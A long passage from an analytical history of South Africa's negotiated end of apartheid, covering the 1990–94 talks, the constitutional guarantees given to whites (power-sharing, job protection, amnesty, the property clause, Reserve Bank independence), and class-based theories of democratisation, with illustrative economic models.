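The Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society to which most cabinet ministers belonged, had helped design apartheid. In 1986 its leaders circulated a discussion paper on the constitutional conditions for Afrikaner survival. They argued that excluding Black people from the highest level of government had become a threat to white survival, and accepted that the head of government might be Black. They still wanted safeguards against one group dominating another. That year the society's chairman, Pieter de Lange, met Thabo Mbeki of the ANC at a conference in New York.

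Other Afrikaners wanted to go back to strict apartheid. Andries Treurnicht and other National Party members of parliament broke away in 1982 over Botha's plan to give Coloured and Indian people a share in government, and founded the Conservative Party. Its supporters were mainly white workers, lower-paid officials and northern farmers, who had the most to lose if the state stopped protecting them. Business owners and professionals relied less on that protection and more on foreign loans and markets. Wood argues that the weak economy broke up the National Party's old alliance of white unions, Afrikaner business and state employees.

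White voters moved away from the National Party in both directions:

| | 1987 election | 1989 election |
|---|---|---|
| National Party | 52% (123 seats) | 48% (94 seats) |
| Conservative Party | 27% (22 seats) | 31% (39 seats) |
| Progressive Federal Party (1987), Democratic Party (1989) | 14% (19 seats) | 20% (33 seats) |

Botha had a stroke in January 1989 and gave up the party leadership. De Klerk beat the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, by 69 votes to 61 in the parliamentary caucus to succeed him. Botha stayed on as president until August, when his cabinet forced him out. De Klerk had led the party in the conservative Transvaal and had shown little sign of wanting reform, but he did not belong to the circle of generals and security officials around Botha.

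### The decision of 2 February 1990

De Klerk allowed protest marches in September 1989 and released senior ANC prisoners in October. At the opening of parliament on 2 February 1990 he legalised the ANC, the Communist Party and other banned organisations, suspended executions, and said he would free Mandela, who walked out of prison nine days later. The state of emergency stayed in force for the time being.

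The emergency had contained the revolt but had not produced Black leaders who would accept less than a vote in parliament, so an agreement with anyone but the ANC would have been worthless. The ANC had also just lost much of its Soviet support, and De Klerk expected to negotiate from strength. He had won an election five months earlier and, with the Democrats' supporters, could count on about two-thirds of white voters. Waiting might have strengthened the Conservatives. He also still believed he could secure a lasting share of power for whites.

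### Did business push the state or follow it?

The main evidence that business led is its public record. Business organisations asked for Mandela's release more than four years before the government agreed. Wood also argues that Relly's trip made it easier for others to go, and that business leaders shifted the balance inside the regime towards those willing to compromise.

But the government met ANC members before Relly did, and it dealt with Mandela through its own officials. Botha publicly rebuffed the businessmen and, nine months after their trip, declared a nationwide emergency. The government's main concession to their programme in those years was the repeal of the pass laws, which were already failing. Business leaders also lobbied less once the emergency restored some order. When the National Party chose a new leader, it passed over the finance minister, who knew the economic problems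 best.

Business put more pressure on the government by not investing than by lobbying. Ministers could ignore Relly, but they could not make him or anyone else build factories. Without growth, they could not pay for better townships or easily fund an apparatus that, as Wood notes, included five presidents, some 1,500 members of parliament and tens of thousands of local councillors. This pressure did not depend on business leaders' political contacts, and it continued when De Klerk took office.

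## What was the white minority promised in return for giving up power?

When F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, he did not expect to hand the government over to it. Southern Africa Report (1992) noted that he openly promised whites checks and vetoes in any new constitution. His party proposed that the leaders of the largest parties always govern together and take turns as president. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution, and majority rule after that. The settlement of November 1993 was much closer to the ANC's plan, but it included guarantees for those giving up power.

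### The killing during the talks

Political violence killed far more people during the negotiations than during the township revolt. By the usual count, about 3,700 people died in 1990, 2,700 in 1991, 3,300 in 1992 and 3,800 in 1993. The worst year of the revolt, 1986, had 1,300 deaths. Most of those killed during the negotiations died in the war between ANC and Inkatha supporters, which spread in mid-1990 from Natal to the townships and hostels around Johannesburg.

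The ANC blamed a "third force" in the police and army that wanted to weaken it before an election. Callinicos (1996), a Marxist writer, considers the evidence for this overwhelming. Newspapers revealed in July 1991 that the security police had secretly paid for Inkatha rallies. In December 1992 De Klerk retired or suspended 23 military officers after an inquiry into covert operations. In March 1994 a commission led by Judge Richard Goldstone accused senior police generals of helping to supply Inkatha with guns.

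The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later found that a network of serving and former security men had stirred up violence, often with Inkatha members or the far right, but it found little evidence of a single, centrally directed force. De Klerk always denied approving any of the network's actions. In *People's War* (2009), Anthea Jeffery of the South African Institute of Race Relations puts much of the blame on an ANC campaign to destroy its rivals. The supply of guns shows that part of the state armed one side, but the war in Natal had begun in the 1980s and would probably have continued without those guns.

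### From CODESA to an election date

Formal talks opened in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), with 19 parties and governments. The Conservative Party stayed away. When it won a by-election in a National Party seat in February 1992, De Klerk asked white voters whether he should go on negotiating. On 17 March, 69 per cent said yes, on a turnout of about 85 per cent. The Conservatives could no longer claim that he lacked a mandate. Dan O'Meara, a historian interviewed by Southern Africa Report, thought the result would also help De Klerk hold out against the ANC.

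CODESA broke down two months later over the majority needed to adopt a final constitution. The government wanted 75 per cent for some of the constitution's most important parts. In an assembly of 400, 101 members could then have blocked them, compared with 134 under a two-thirds requirement. The ANC offered 70 per cent, and 75 per cent for the bill of rights, provided that a referendum could settle the matter after six months of deadlock. Without that condition, a minority could have kept the interim arrangements, including power-sharing, in force indefinitely. According to South African History Online, the ANC withdrew its offer on 26 May and then decided on a campaign of mass action.

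On 17 June Inkatha supporters from a hostel killed 45 people in Boipatong, a township in the Vaal Triangle, and the ANC broke off talks. Residents said that police had helped the attackers. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission accepted this in 1998, but its Amnesty Committee heard the attackers' testimony and found in 2000 that the police had not taken part.

The ANC and COSATU called a stayaway for 3 and 4 August. Callinicos puts participation at about 4 million, which would make it much larger than the stayaway of June 1988. Cyril Ramaphosa, a former mineworkers' leader who was now the ANC's chief negotiator, described the campaign as a return to "the major power that we had, which was our people". The campaign was meant to strengthen the ANC in the talks, and Ramaphosa kept meeting the government's negotiator, Roelf Meyer, throughout.

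Some leaders hoped that demonstrations could bring the government down, as they had in East Germany. Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990* notes the irony of South African communists copying people who had overthrown a communist state. On 7 September Ronnie Kasrils led marchers through a gap in a fence at Bisho, the capital of the Ciskei homeland. Soldiers opened fire, and after 28 marchers and a soldier died, few people argued for the strategy.

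Mandela and De Klerk signed a Record of Understanding on 26 September. The government accepted that a single elected chamber would write the constitution within a fixed time, bound only by principles agreed in advance. It also agreed to release political prisoners, which Ramaphosa regarded as the turning point. Inkatha's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, rejected the deal and later allied himself with the white right.

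On 10 April 1993 Janusz Waluś, an anti-communist immigrant from Poland, shot dead Chris Hani, the Communist Party's general secretary. A Conservative politician, Clive Derby-Lewis, had supplied the pistol. Workers held two stayaways, and Mandela, not De Klerk, went on television to appeal for calm. Callinicos quotes the journalist Patti Waldmeir, who judged that the murder and the reaction to it permanently shifted the balance of power towards the ANC, which could now insist on an election date. In June the negotiators settled on 27 April 1994.

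They required a two-thirds majority in the assembly to pass the final constitution. If the assembly could not reach it, 60 per cent of voters in a referendum could approve a text instead. After the election the ANC held 312 of the assembly's 490 seats, 15 short of two-thirds, so it needed votes from other parties.

### Seats in cabinet and jobs in the civil service

The main concession to whites came from Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party and a former chief of staff of MK. In 1992 he argued that the ANC would win any free election but would take over an army, police force and civil service run by the same people as before, while the economy stayed in the same hands. These people could wreck a new government, so he wanted to give them less reason to try.

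*Winning democracy in South Africa* (Dixon, 1992) quotes Slovo's two most controversial proposals. A "sunset clause" would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years, without letting minority parties paralyse the cabinet. The government would also honour officials' contracts or compensate them for retiring. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, Slovo recognised that the ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

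ANC militants called the proposals "monstrous", The Independent reported. Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, thought that by keeping the old police and army the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre", because when democrats elsewhere had indulged soldiers, the soldiers had only grown bolder. Slovo replied that the concessions would separate ordinary officials from the hard right. He also warned that waiting was risky because the economy was getting worse and people might be harder to mobilise in two years. The ANC's executive accepted temporary power-sharing in late November 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times article *ANC Makes Key Concessions on S. Africa Power* (1992).

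Under the interim constitution, a party with at least 5 per cent of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim places in a Government of National Unity for up to five years. A party with 20 per cent could name a deputy president. The ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and Inkatha 43. The formula divided their combined 377 seats by 28, one more than the number of ministries, which gave one ministry for every 13.46 seats. The ANC got 18 ministers, the National Party six and Inkatha three.

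Power-sharing was the guarantee the National Party had fought hardest for, and it was the shortest-lived. The party won only two seats more than it needed to make De Klerk a deputy president. He had no veto, because the cabinet had to seek consensus but did not have to reach it. The party left the government in June 1996, after two years, and the final constitution did not require power-sharing.

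The job guarantees lasted longer. Officials kept their posts, and the interim constitution protected their pensions. The outgoing government had borrowed to build up the pension fund, which added to the debt its successor inherited. Jordan's fear of a counter-revolution from within did not come true. Georg Meiring, the last chief of the old Defence Force, commanded the new one until 1998, when he resigned after giving Mandela a false report of a left-wing plot.

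### Amnesty

Members of the security forces risked prosecution under a new government, as well as losing their jobs. De Klerk's government wanted a general amnesty that would not require them to confess in public. In 1992 it enacted its own law allowing secret indemnities, despite failing to get it through all three chambers of parliament. The negotiators then used the closing passage of the interim constitution to promise amnesty for politically motivated crimes, and left the details to the next parliament.

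That parliament, with its ANC majority, made the promise conditional. From 1995 each applicant for amnesty had to disclose everything about a particular act and show that it had a political aim. Those who succeeded could not be prosecuted or sued. Victims' families, including that of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody in 1977, challenged the law. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996, reasoning that the transition had also needed the agreement of the people who felt threatened by it.

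The usual count is 7,112 amnesty applications, 849 grants and 5,392 refusals. Later decisions raised the number of people granted amnesty to nearly 1,200. Many of those refused were ordinary prisoners hoping for release. Only about 300 applicants came from the old state's security forces, mostly from the police and very few from the army. The committee also refused Waluś and Derby-Lewis.

Those who had not received amnesty were supposed to face trial, but prosecutors pursued very few of the roughly 300 cases that the Commission passed to them. Many members of the security forces could therefore expect to escape trial without confessing, which in practice gave them the general amnesty they had asked for. In May 2025 President Ramaphosa appointed a judicial inquiry into whether politicians had blocked the cases.

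### The property clause

Property owners feared that an ANC government would take land, mines and factories, since the ANC's programme had called for nationalisation. The interim and final constitutions both protected owners, but the final one gave the state more power to take property.

| | Interim constitution (section 28) | Final constitution (section 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic protection | A right to acquire and hold rights in property | No such right, but a ban on arbitrary deprivation |
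| When the state may expropriate | For public purposes only | For a public purpose or in the public interest, which includes land reform |
| Compensation | "Just and equitable"; factors include market value, the history of acquisition and the owners' investment | "Just and equitable"; factors include market value, the history of acquisition and the state's own investment and subsidies |
| Land reform | Claims for lost land, in separate sections | Claims for lost land, and a duty on the state to widen access to land |

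Both texts made market value only one factor among several. If a farm would sell for 10 million rand, and 4 million of that comes from a dam and cheap loans that the apartheid government provided, a court can take the subsidy into account under the final text and award 6 million. But judges have usually stayed close to market value. In one case the Land Claims Court awarded 1.5 million rand for land worth 1.8 million, and the Supreme Court of Appeal raised the award to 1.8 million.

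The clause also allows people who lost land through racial laws to claim it back, or to seek other redress, only if they lost it after 19 June 1913, when the Natives Land Act restricted African ownership to the reserves. Most white conquest had happened earlier. People filed about 80,000 claims by the deadline at the end of 1998, most of them from towns, where many claimants took money instead of land.

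The ANC redistributed farmland much more slowly than it had promised. It had planned to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland by 1999, then moved the date to 2014 and later extended it again. By the late 2010s the government's programmes had transferred between 8 and 10 per cent. Estimates that also count private purchases by Black buyers and claims settled in money range from about 17 to 25 per cent. A 2017 government audit found that whites held 72 per cent of individually owned farmland and Africans held 4 per cent.

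The property clause does not explain most of this delay. The government bought land from willing sellers at prices they accepted, although the constitution allowed it to expropriate land and pay less. It usually spent less than 1 per cent of its budget on land reform. In 2017 a panel that parliament had set up under the former president Kgalema Motlanthe blamed corruption, small budgets and weak administration more than the duty to pay compensation.

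### The Expropriation Act

The ANC nevertheless tried to change the clause. On 7 December 2021 an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation got 204 votes in parliament, 63 short of the two-thirds it needed. The Democratic Alliance (DA), a liberal party with strong white support, opposed it, as did the Economic Freedom Fighters, a party to the ANC's left that wanted the state to hold all land.

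The ANC then used an ordinary law. President Ramaphosa assented to the Expropriation Act on 22 December 2024, according to Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, and the government published it a month later. Section 12(3) of the South African Government's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) gives examples of when it may be just to pay nothing for land taken in the public interest:

- the owner is not using the land and holds it mainly to profit from a rise in its price;
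- a state body got the land for nothing and does not need it;
- the owner has abandoned it;
- the state has invested at least as much in the land as it is worth.

Few working farms would fit this list, but it is not exhaustive. In February 2025 President Donald Trump cited the Act when he cut American aid to South Africa and offered Afrikaners refugee status. By then the DA was governing in coalition with the ANC, which had lost its majority in 2024. Khumalo reported in *Macpherson* that the DA's Dean Macpherson, the public works minister, had already said nobody would lose private property without compensation while he was minister.

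The DA also joined the Afrikaner lobby group AfriForum and others in asking the Western Cape High Court to strike down provisions of the Expropriation Act. Three judges heard the case over five days in August 2026 (Hawker, *Unpacked*, 2026). AfriForum argued that the constitution requires officials to start from the owner's loss, whereas officials at about 400 authorities would now start by asking whether they could pay nothing (Sunday Times, *Expropriation Act's no compensation provisions undermine constitution*, 2026). Mark Oppenheimer, a lawyer for another challenger, argued that "you cannot pay an amount of nothing". Ramaphosa's lawyer answered that compensation still had to be just and equitable, that nil was only one possible result, and that the courts had the last word (Sunday Times, *Presidency defends 'just and equitable' standard in Expropriation Act*, 2026).

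By early October 2026 the court had not ruled, and Ramaphosa had not brought the Act into force. Meanwhile, judges were enforcing the existing law's limits on the state. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal stopped the city of Tshwane from expropriating land that hundreds of people had occupied, as Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* describes. The city had been ordered to rehouse the occupiers. The judges found that it was trying to avoid doing so and had named no law that let it take the land for that purpose.

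### The Reserve Bank

A government can also reduce people's wealth through inflation. If prices rise by 15 per cent a year, as they did in 1991, savings of 100,000 rand will buy about half as much after five years. At 5 per cent they will buy more than three-quarters as much. Whites held most of the country's savings and pensions, and many feared that an ANC government would order the central bank to pay for its promises.

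Both constitutions therefore required the Reserve Bank to protect the value of the currency and made it independent of ministers. Mandela kept Chris Stals, whom the National Party had appointed as governor, until 1999. Stals brought inflation down and kept interest rates high, which made borrowing expensive for employers and home buyers. The president still appoints the governor, though, and the government sets the inflation target.

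### Who owns the wealth now?

Callinicos cites figures for 1991 in which the richest tenth of households received more than half of national income and the poorest 40 per cent received 4 per cent. Wealth was more concentrated than income and has remained so. The economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin combined tax records with household surveys for 1993 to 2017, and found that the richest tenth of adults owned about 86 per cent of all wealth and that this share had not fallen since the end of apartheid.

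By recent estimates, a typical African household has about 5 per cent of the wealth of a typical white one. The gap in income is smaller. In 2022–23, households headed by whites had an average income of about 676,000 rand a year, almost five times the 144,000 rand of those headed by Africans, according to a Statistics South Africa survey. A Black middle class and some very rich Black investors have emerged since 1994, but mass unemployment has kept most African families from saving anything.

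### Did the ANC give away the economy?

The political economist Patrick Bond, who helped draft policy for Mandela's government, argued in *Elite Transition* (2000) that ANC leaders had bypassed their supporters to make an economic bargain with business. His evidence includes the Reserve Bank's independence, the decision to honour apartheid's debts, and an $850 million loan from the International Monetary Fund in December 1993, which came with commitments to restrain spending. Marais says in *South Africa Pushed to the Limit* that the conglomerates, especially those in finance, were the transition's big winners. Callinicos argues that ordinary people's expectations should have counted for more because popular protest had won the concessions.

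Defenders of the settlement reply that without guarantees there would have been no handover, or there would have been a war. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the Defence Force, claimed to be training a formidable army of Afrikaners. In March 1994 he sent thousands of armed men to rescue the president of the Bophuthatswana homeland from a popular revolt. The homeland's soldiers mutinied and turned on them, and members of a neo-Nazi group who had joined the expedition fired at people in the streets. Viljoen then broke with his allies and took part in the election. The far right could not have won a war on its own, but it would have been much more dangerous with the army and police on its side. The promises of jobs, pensions and amnesty gave soldiers and police a reason not to join it.

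That argument does not cover the property clause or the Reserve Bank's independence, which mainly protected people who had money but no troops. These people could threaten to invest elsewhere, and the threat was credible after a decade of capital flight. But the guarantees did not stop the outflow, which increased after the 1994 election.

The settlement also left the ANC more freedom than it used. The constitution did not require it to buy land at the seller's price, to adopt the strict budget plan of 1996, or to let Anglo American and other big companies move their main share listings to London. Bond and Marais have a strong case against these decisions, but the ANC made most of them after the election. Its leaders feared losing investors and lenders, and after the Soviet collapse they had no obvious alternative to the market.

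Organised workers could still change the terms. The interim constitution recognised employers' right to lock workers out in a dispute, and the National Party wanted to keep that right. On 30 April 1996 COSATU held a one-day national strike against the lock-out clause, and a week later the assembly adopted a final constitution that protected the right to strike and omitted the lock-out right. People waiting for land had no comparable way to pressure the government.

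## Do theories of democracy explain why rulers yield to workers they need?

COSATU could strike against the lock-out clause because employers needed its members. Social scientists disagree about how much this kind of leverage also helps people win the vote. The American sociologist Barrington Moore began with how landowners obtained their workers, while Elisabeth Wood begins with how a long revolt affects the owners of mines, farms and factories. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model the moment when rulers must choose between using force and sharing power.

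### Landowners who relied on the state for workers

Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) examines why some countries became democracies as they modernised while others turned fascist or communist. Much of his explanation concerns the countryside. British landowners mostly hired workers on an open market. Landowners in eastern Europe used the state to hold workers on the land, a system Moore called "labour-repressive". They had a special reason to oppose democracy, because voters would abolish the laws that supplied their workers. Moore also thought that democracy needed a strong urban business class, and wrote "No bourgeois, no democracy".

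Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens gave workers a larger part in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), which compares Western Europe with Latin America and the Caribbean. They found that organised workers had pushed for the vote more consistently than any other class, while business owners seldom wanted it for everyone. They argued that industry promotes democracy because it brings workers together in places where they can organise and weakens the big landowners. According to Wood, they also widened Moore's category to include all landowners who needed many workers, since the freedom to form unions would force even those who did not use coercion to pay higher wages.

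South Africa fits much of this. Farmers, who depended heavily on the pass laws, were the last employers to accept reform, and African unions became one of the few legal centres of opposition. Tom Lodge applied a similar class argument in a seminar paper a month before the 1994 election. He argued that repression had helped the economy grow until about 1970, but that this growth had also produced urban workers with more schooling and skills. By the early 1970s they still lacked basic rights but had far more bargaining power. Lodge thought pressure from these workers and other excluded people was the decisive cause of the transition.

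Business owners and white workers fit these theories less well. South Africa had a powerful business class from the late nineteenth century, and for most of the next hundred years it lived comfortably with white rule. White workers organised early, but they used their organisations and their votes to defend the colour bar. Workers' organisations therefore demanded democracy only where the law shut their members out. Moore's category of labour-repressive agriculture is also too narrow, because South African mine owners relied on state coercion as much as farmers did.

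### How revolt changes what owners want

Wood extends Moore's idea from farming to whole societies. She distinguishes economic elites, who own or control production, from regime elites, who hold state power. In what she calls an oligarchic society, economic elites earn more when the state coerces workers than they would in a free labour market. They quarrel with regime elites over taxes, but the two groups unite when workers organise.

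Her other example is El Salvador, where landowners relied on the army and death squads to keep farm workers from organising. A civil war ended with a peace agreement in January 1992, and the country held its first inclusive elections in March 1994, a month before South Africa did.

A simplified example shows how revolt can change the owners' preferences. The figures are invented, in millions of rand a year.

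| | Owners' income | Workers' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, with order | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Coercion, with continuing revolt | 65 | 30 | 95 |
| Democracy | 80 | 60 | 140 |

In a hypothetical example, owners earn 100 million while the police keep order and would earn 80 million under democracy, so they oppose it. Strikes, boycotts and sanctions then cut their income to 65 million. If the army can contain the revolt but not end it, owners now gain 15 million by accepting democracy. This change in their interests may last, because they also have reason to move their money into businesses that depend less on coerced labour.

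Workers also gain from peace, which is why Wood thinks mutual dependence makes a bargain possible. The two sides together earn 45 million more in peace than in revolt because they produce the income jointly. If they were fighting over land they farmed separately, peace would save the cost of the war, but each side might gain more by driving the other out. South African employers could drive out particular workers but not the whole workforce.

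A bargain also needs leaders who can get their side to keep it. Wood argues that years of revolt turned the ANC's leaders into an "insurgent counter-elite", representatives of the excluded without whom no settlement would last. The ANC got the vote and accepted a market economy with little change in ownership, while owners accepted elections and got constitutional protection for their property.

This account fits several features of the South African settlement, including the property clause. It also explains how rulers could depend on black workers and still repress them for so long. That dependence made a bargain possible, but owners had no reason to want one until revolt made coercion harder to sustain. By 1990 they also had less to lose from a bargain, since African unions had been legal for a decade and parliament had repealed the pass laws.

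The link from owners to the government is weaker. Wood argues that economic elites pressed regime elites to negotiate, but falling investment probably influenced the government more than their lobbying did, so owners could have changed policy without intending to.

Wood's 2001 article compares South Africa and El Salvador using John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for a cause that otherwise different cases share. The two countries differed in industrialisation, the rule of law and ethnic divisions, but both had a sustained revolt and then democracy. Both reached settlements as the Cold War ended and their guerrilla movements lost foreign backers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of those changes from the effect of revolt. It also leaves out countries where a long revolt failed, so it cannot show how often revolt succeeds.

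### A model of rulers' choices

In their chapter *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of power. De jure power is what political institutions give people, such as the vote, while de facto power is what a group can do to others by force. A majority without votes may have de facto power for a time, for example during an economic crisis, but lose it when the crisis passes.

Rulers who need the labour of an excluded majority can make concessions, use force or give up power. They can take back concessions once the danger is over, so excluded people may insist on the vote, which gives them power later as well as now.

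Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with South Africa, where they write that the government promised after the Soweto revolt to stop creating homelands and then broke its word. The example is poor, because Transkei became "independent" four months after the revolt began and Bophuthatswana the next year, so there was hardly a pause. A better example is the government's suspension of pass-law enforcement in the big cities in 1942, when it needed workers. It later brought the controls back, and Africans had no votes with which to stop it.

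The model has a rich minority who rule and a poor majority who do not. The letters below are simpler than those in the book:

- d is the rich people's share of the population, and s is their share of income.
- m is the share of all income that a revolution would destroy.
- k is the share of their income that the rich lose if they repress a revolt.
- t is the tax rate that the poor would choose in a democracy. The government shares out the revenue equally.
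- C is the share of all income that taxation wastes.

After a revolution the poor take everything that is left, which is 1 − m of the old income. Before it they have 1 − s, so revolt is a threat when s is greater than m.

In a democracy the rich pay ts in tax and get back their share of the revenue, d(t − C). Their net loss is t(s − d) + dC, while repression costs them ks. Repression therefore pays when

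ks < t(s − d) + dC

Suppose a country has 100 people and an income of 1,000 rand a week, of which the 14 rich people have 700 rand, so d = 0.14 and s = 0.7. With t = 0.3 and C = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.175. Dividing by 0.7 gives a threshold for k of 0.25. The rich repress if repression costs them less than a quarter of their income and give up power if it costs more. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for South Africa.

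The table gives weekly income per person in rand.

| | Each rich person | Each poor person |
|---|---|---|
| No revolt | 50.00 | 3.49 |
| Repression that costs 10% of income | 45.00 | 3.14 |
| Repression that costs 30% of income | 35.00 | 2.44 |
| Democracy | 37.50 | 4.94 |
| Revolution that destroys 60% of income | 0 | 4.65 |

Here revolt is a real threat, because each poor person would get 4.65 rand after a revolution instead of 3.49. Democracy prevents it by giving each of them 4.94. The rich could also keep power and promise the same tax, but the poor would have to believe the promise was at least 80 per cent likely to be kept. Otherwise they would do better to revolt, and the rich could prevent that only by force or democracy. A longer version of the model, in which the threat of revolt comes and goes over many periods, gives similar results.

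### Does the model fit South Africa?

The model plausibly explains the long delay. White people stood to lose much from majority rule, and Acemoglu and Robinson think repression was relatively easy because it fell on a group officials could readily identify by race. In their view, several developments then changed these conditions. Sanctions and disorder made repression harder to sustain, while the legalisation of African unions had already reduced what white people stood to lose. They add that capital had become more mobile and that inequality had been falling since the mid-1970s.

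Nobody has measured most of these quantities for South Africa, so the model shows how such changes could matter but not how much each one did. Coulibaly estimates that after 1985 output per worker was on average 9.5 per cent below its earlier trend, a much smaller gap than the illustrative threshold of 25 per cent. But the gap was growing, and at the growth rates he gives, it would have reached 25 per cent after about 21 years. Rulers who looked that far ahead had reason to settle sooner.

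In the example, falling inequality lowers the threshold only slightly if the tax rate stays the same. If the share of income going to the rich drops from 70 to 62 per cent, the threshold falls from 25 to about 24 per cent. The effect would be larger in the full model, because the poor would also choose a lower tax.

A lower expected tax matters more. If t is 0.2 and C is 0.02, the threshold falls to about 16 per cent. *Political transition in a small open economy*, a working paper on South Africa's transition, gives one reason why the rich might expect a lower tax: if they can credibly threaten to move their money abroad, a future government has to tax them less. This makes democracy easier for them to accept. The paper argues that the growth of South Africa's financial sector made this threat a major part of the bargain.

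The poor must still gain enough from the settlement to accept it. At the lower tax, each poor person in the example gets 4.59 rand, slightly less than the 4.65 they would get from revolution, so the settlement would fail. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that democracy will not bring stability if it offers the majority too little.

But South Africa's majority could not rely on a revolution. In the basic model a revolution always succeeds if enough people join it. In 1990 the South African army was intact, and MK was further from defeating it than in 1988. Lodge describes a "social stalemate" between a government that could rule only by force and an opposition that lacked the force to overthrow it. The threat that mattered was continued disorder without a victory for either side, which is closer to Wood's account.

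### Being needed and being able to disrupt

The model's two conditions do not depend on whether the rich need the poor to work for them. The arithmetic would be the same if the 86 poor people were farmers who had never worked for a rich person. A later chapter of the book adds labour to the economy but still gives workers no way to withdraw it.

Acemoglu and Robinson mention strikes among the threats that can force rulers to make concessions, such as the two-month stoppage at Venezuela's state oil company after December 2002. They treat strikes as a temporary form of power, because strikers also hurt themselves and their families. They also write that the African majority had become "more vital to the sustenance of the white economy", but their conditions for revolt and repression include no term for this dependence.

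Workers have one source of power if production stops without them. People who can riot, block roads or make an area dangerous to govern have another, whether or not anyone employs them. South Africans had these kinds of power in different combinations:

| | Able to disrupt | Hardly able to disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Employers needed them | Union members in the mid-1980s | African workers in the 1960s |
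| Employers did not need them | Unemployed young people in the townships | People whom officials had moved to the homelands as "non-productive" |

South Africa's rulers needed African workers in the 1960s, but those workers had almost no organisations left and won almost nothing politically. Unemployed young people had no labour to withdraw, yet they helped to drive out the township councils. The rulers also needed the miners who went on strike in 1987, but the miners could stop production for only three weeks.

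The two kinds of power also strengthen each other. Suppose repression keeps a fifth of workers from their jobs, through arrests or fighting. If nobody can replace them and output falls in proportion, the rich lose about a fifth of their income, so k is already 0.2 before they pay for any police. If employers can hire replacements the next day, k is little more than the cost of the police. Dependence on workers therefore makes repression more expensive, but it does not change whether the poor would gain from a revolution.

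This also helps explain why the government found townships harder to deal with than mines. Anglo American could dismiss strikers and hire from a long queue of job seekers, but the government could not replace the residents of Soweto. Its attempts to control them kept many from reaching jobs that employers needed done.

### Did the poor force democracy, or did rising elites want it?

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that democracy comes more often from groups that are growing richer but have little say in government than from the poor demanding a share of the rich's income. These rising groups fear that the state will take their property, so they want a parliament that can restrain it. In data going back to the nineteenth century, they find that high income inequality, which often accompanies new industrial wealth, makes a transition to democracy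 more likely, while unequal landownership makes it less likely.

The argument does not fit South Africa's richest business owners, who already had the vote and expected the ANC, not the National Party, to nationalise their companies. It better fits Black South Africans who were gaining skills and income without political rights. Metal operators, clerks and shop owners had more to protect than the poorest people in the homelands, and many of them were active in unions and civic associations. But the revolt also relied on unemployed youths and hostel dwellers, and the ANC campaigned for one person, one vote and a redistribution of wealth, not for protection against taxes.

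Michael Albertus tested Moore's claim about landowners in *Landowners and Democracy* (2017), using data on how far farming depended on labour in countries around the world since 1930. He found that labour-dependent farming held democracy back for much of that time, but began to favour it from about the 1970s. Albertus suggests that landowners had come to fear land reform and rural revolt under dictators, and preferred a democracy whose rules would protect their property.

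South African farmers were an exception to this newer pattern. The white government gave them cheap loans and helped keep their workers on the farms, so they had no reason to fear it as landowners elsewhere feared dictators. Many voted for the Conservatives. They still benefited from the protection Albertus describes, because the constitution safeguarded existing property and the ANC redistributed land slowly.

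Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners resist democracy more than industrialists do because land is easy to tax and cannot be moved abroad, and because fighting damages factories more than land. But a gold mine is as hard to move as a farm, and the head of the mining group Anglo American led the first business delegation to the ANC, perhaps because the group also owned factories.

Albertus and Victor Menaldo argue that elites often shape democracy to suit themselves. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, quotes their definition of an "elite-biased democracy", in which free elections come with "institutional devices that codify the rights and interests of the economic elites". It reports that they see South Africa's elite-driven transition as far from exceptional. Acemoglu and Robinson reach a related conclusion in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006), which models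 landowners and workers. In their model, democracy gives workers more formal power, but landowners can respond by investing in informal power, such as lobbying, and may keep the economic rules they prefer.

The wealth figures since 1994 support the idea that the old owners kept much of their advantage. They are weaker evidence of who forced the change, because the bargain Wood describes would also have let owners keep that advantage. The order of events favours Wood's account, since the main business organisations jointly called for reform only after the township revolt had begun.

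## What happened when mines and farms needed fewer Black workers?

Wood's explanation of the settlement depends on employers being unable to do without Black workers as a group. But jobs on white-owned farms had been disappearing since about 1970, and the gold mines began shedding workers in the late 1980s. By 1994, according to Nattrass and Seekings, more than a third of the African labour force wanted work but could not find it.

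### Maize, task by task

In the 1940s many African families on white-owned farms ploughed with their own oxen and kept part of the land for their own crops. South Africa had about 20,000 tractors in 1946 and almost 120,000 by 1960. A farmer with a tractor did not need a tenant's oxen, and he wanted their grazing land for maize. One former tenant quoted in Budlender (1984), *Agriculture and Technology*, remembered that when the tractors came, farmers "told us to sell our cattle".

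Tractors also created work at first, because farmers ploughed more land that people still had to weed and reap by hand. *Agricultural Employment Crisis in South Africa* (Simbi and Aliber, 2000) places the peak in demand for farm labour around 1970.

The best evidence on what happened next comes from *Mechanizing farming* (1984) by Michael de Klerk, an economist at the University of Cape Town. He surveyed 61 maize farms in six districts of the western Transvaal, which in most years grew more maize than any other region. His data cover reaping, delivery and weeding from 1968 to 1981, but not ploughing.

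| | By hand | By machine or chemical | Share using the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaping | Teams of 10 to 200 people broke off the heads of maize and put them in sacks for threshing | A combine harvester reaped and threshed at once | 25–30% of the maize area in 1968, about 95% in 1981 |
| Delivery | Men filled, weighed, loaded and stacked 90 kg sacks | Vehicles carried loose grain to silos | 54% of the crop in 1968, nearly all by 1977 |
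| Weeding | Teams hoed between the rows | Farmers sprayed weedkiller | 15% of the crop area in 1968, about 95% in 1981 |

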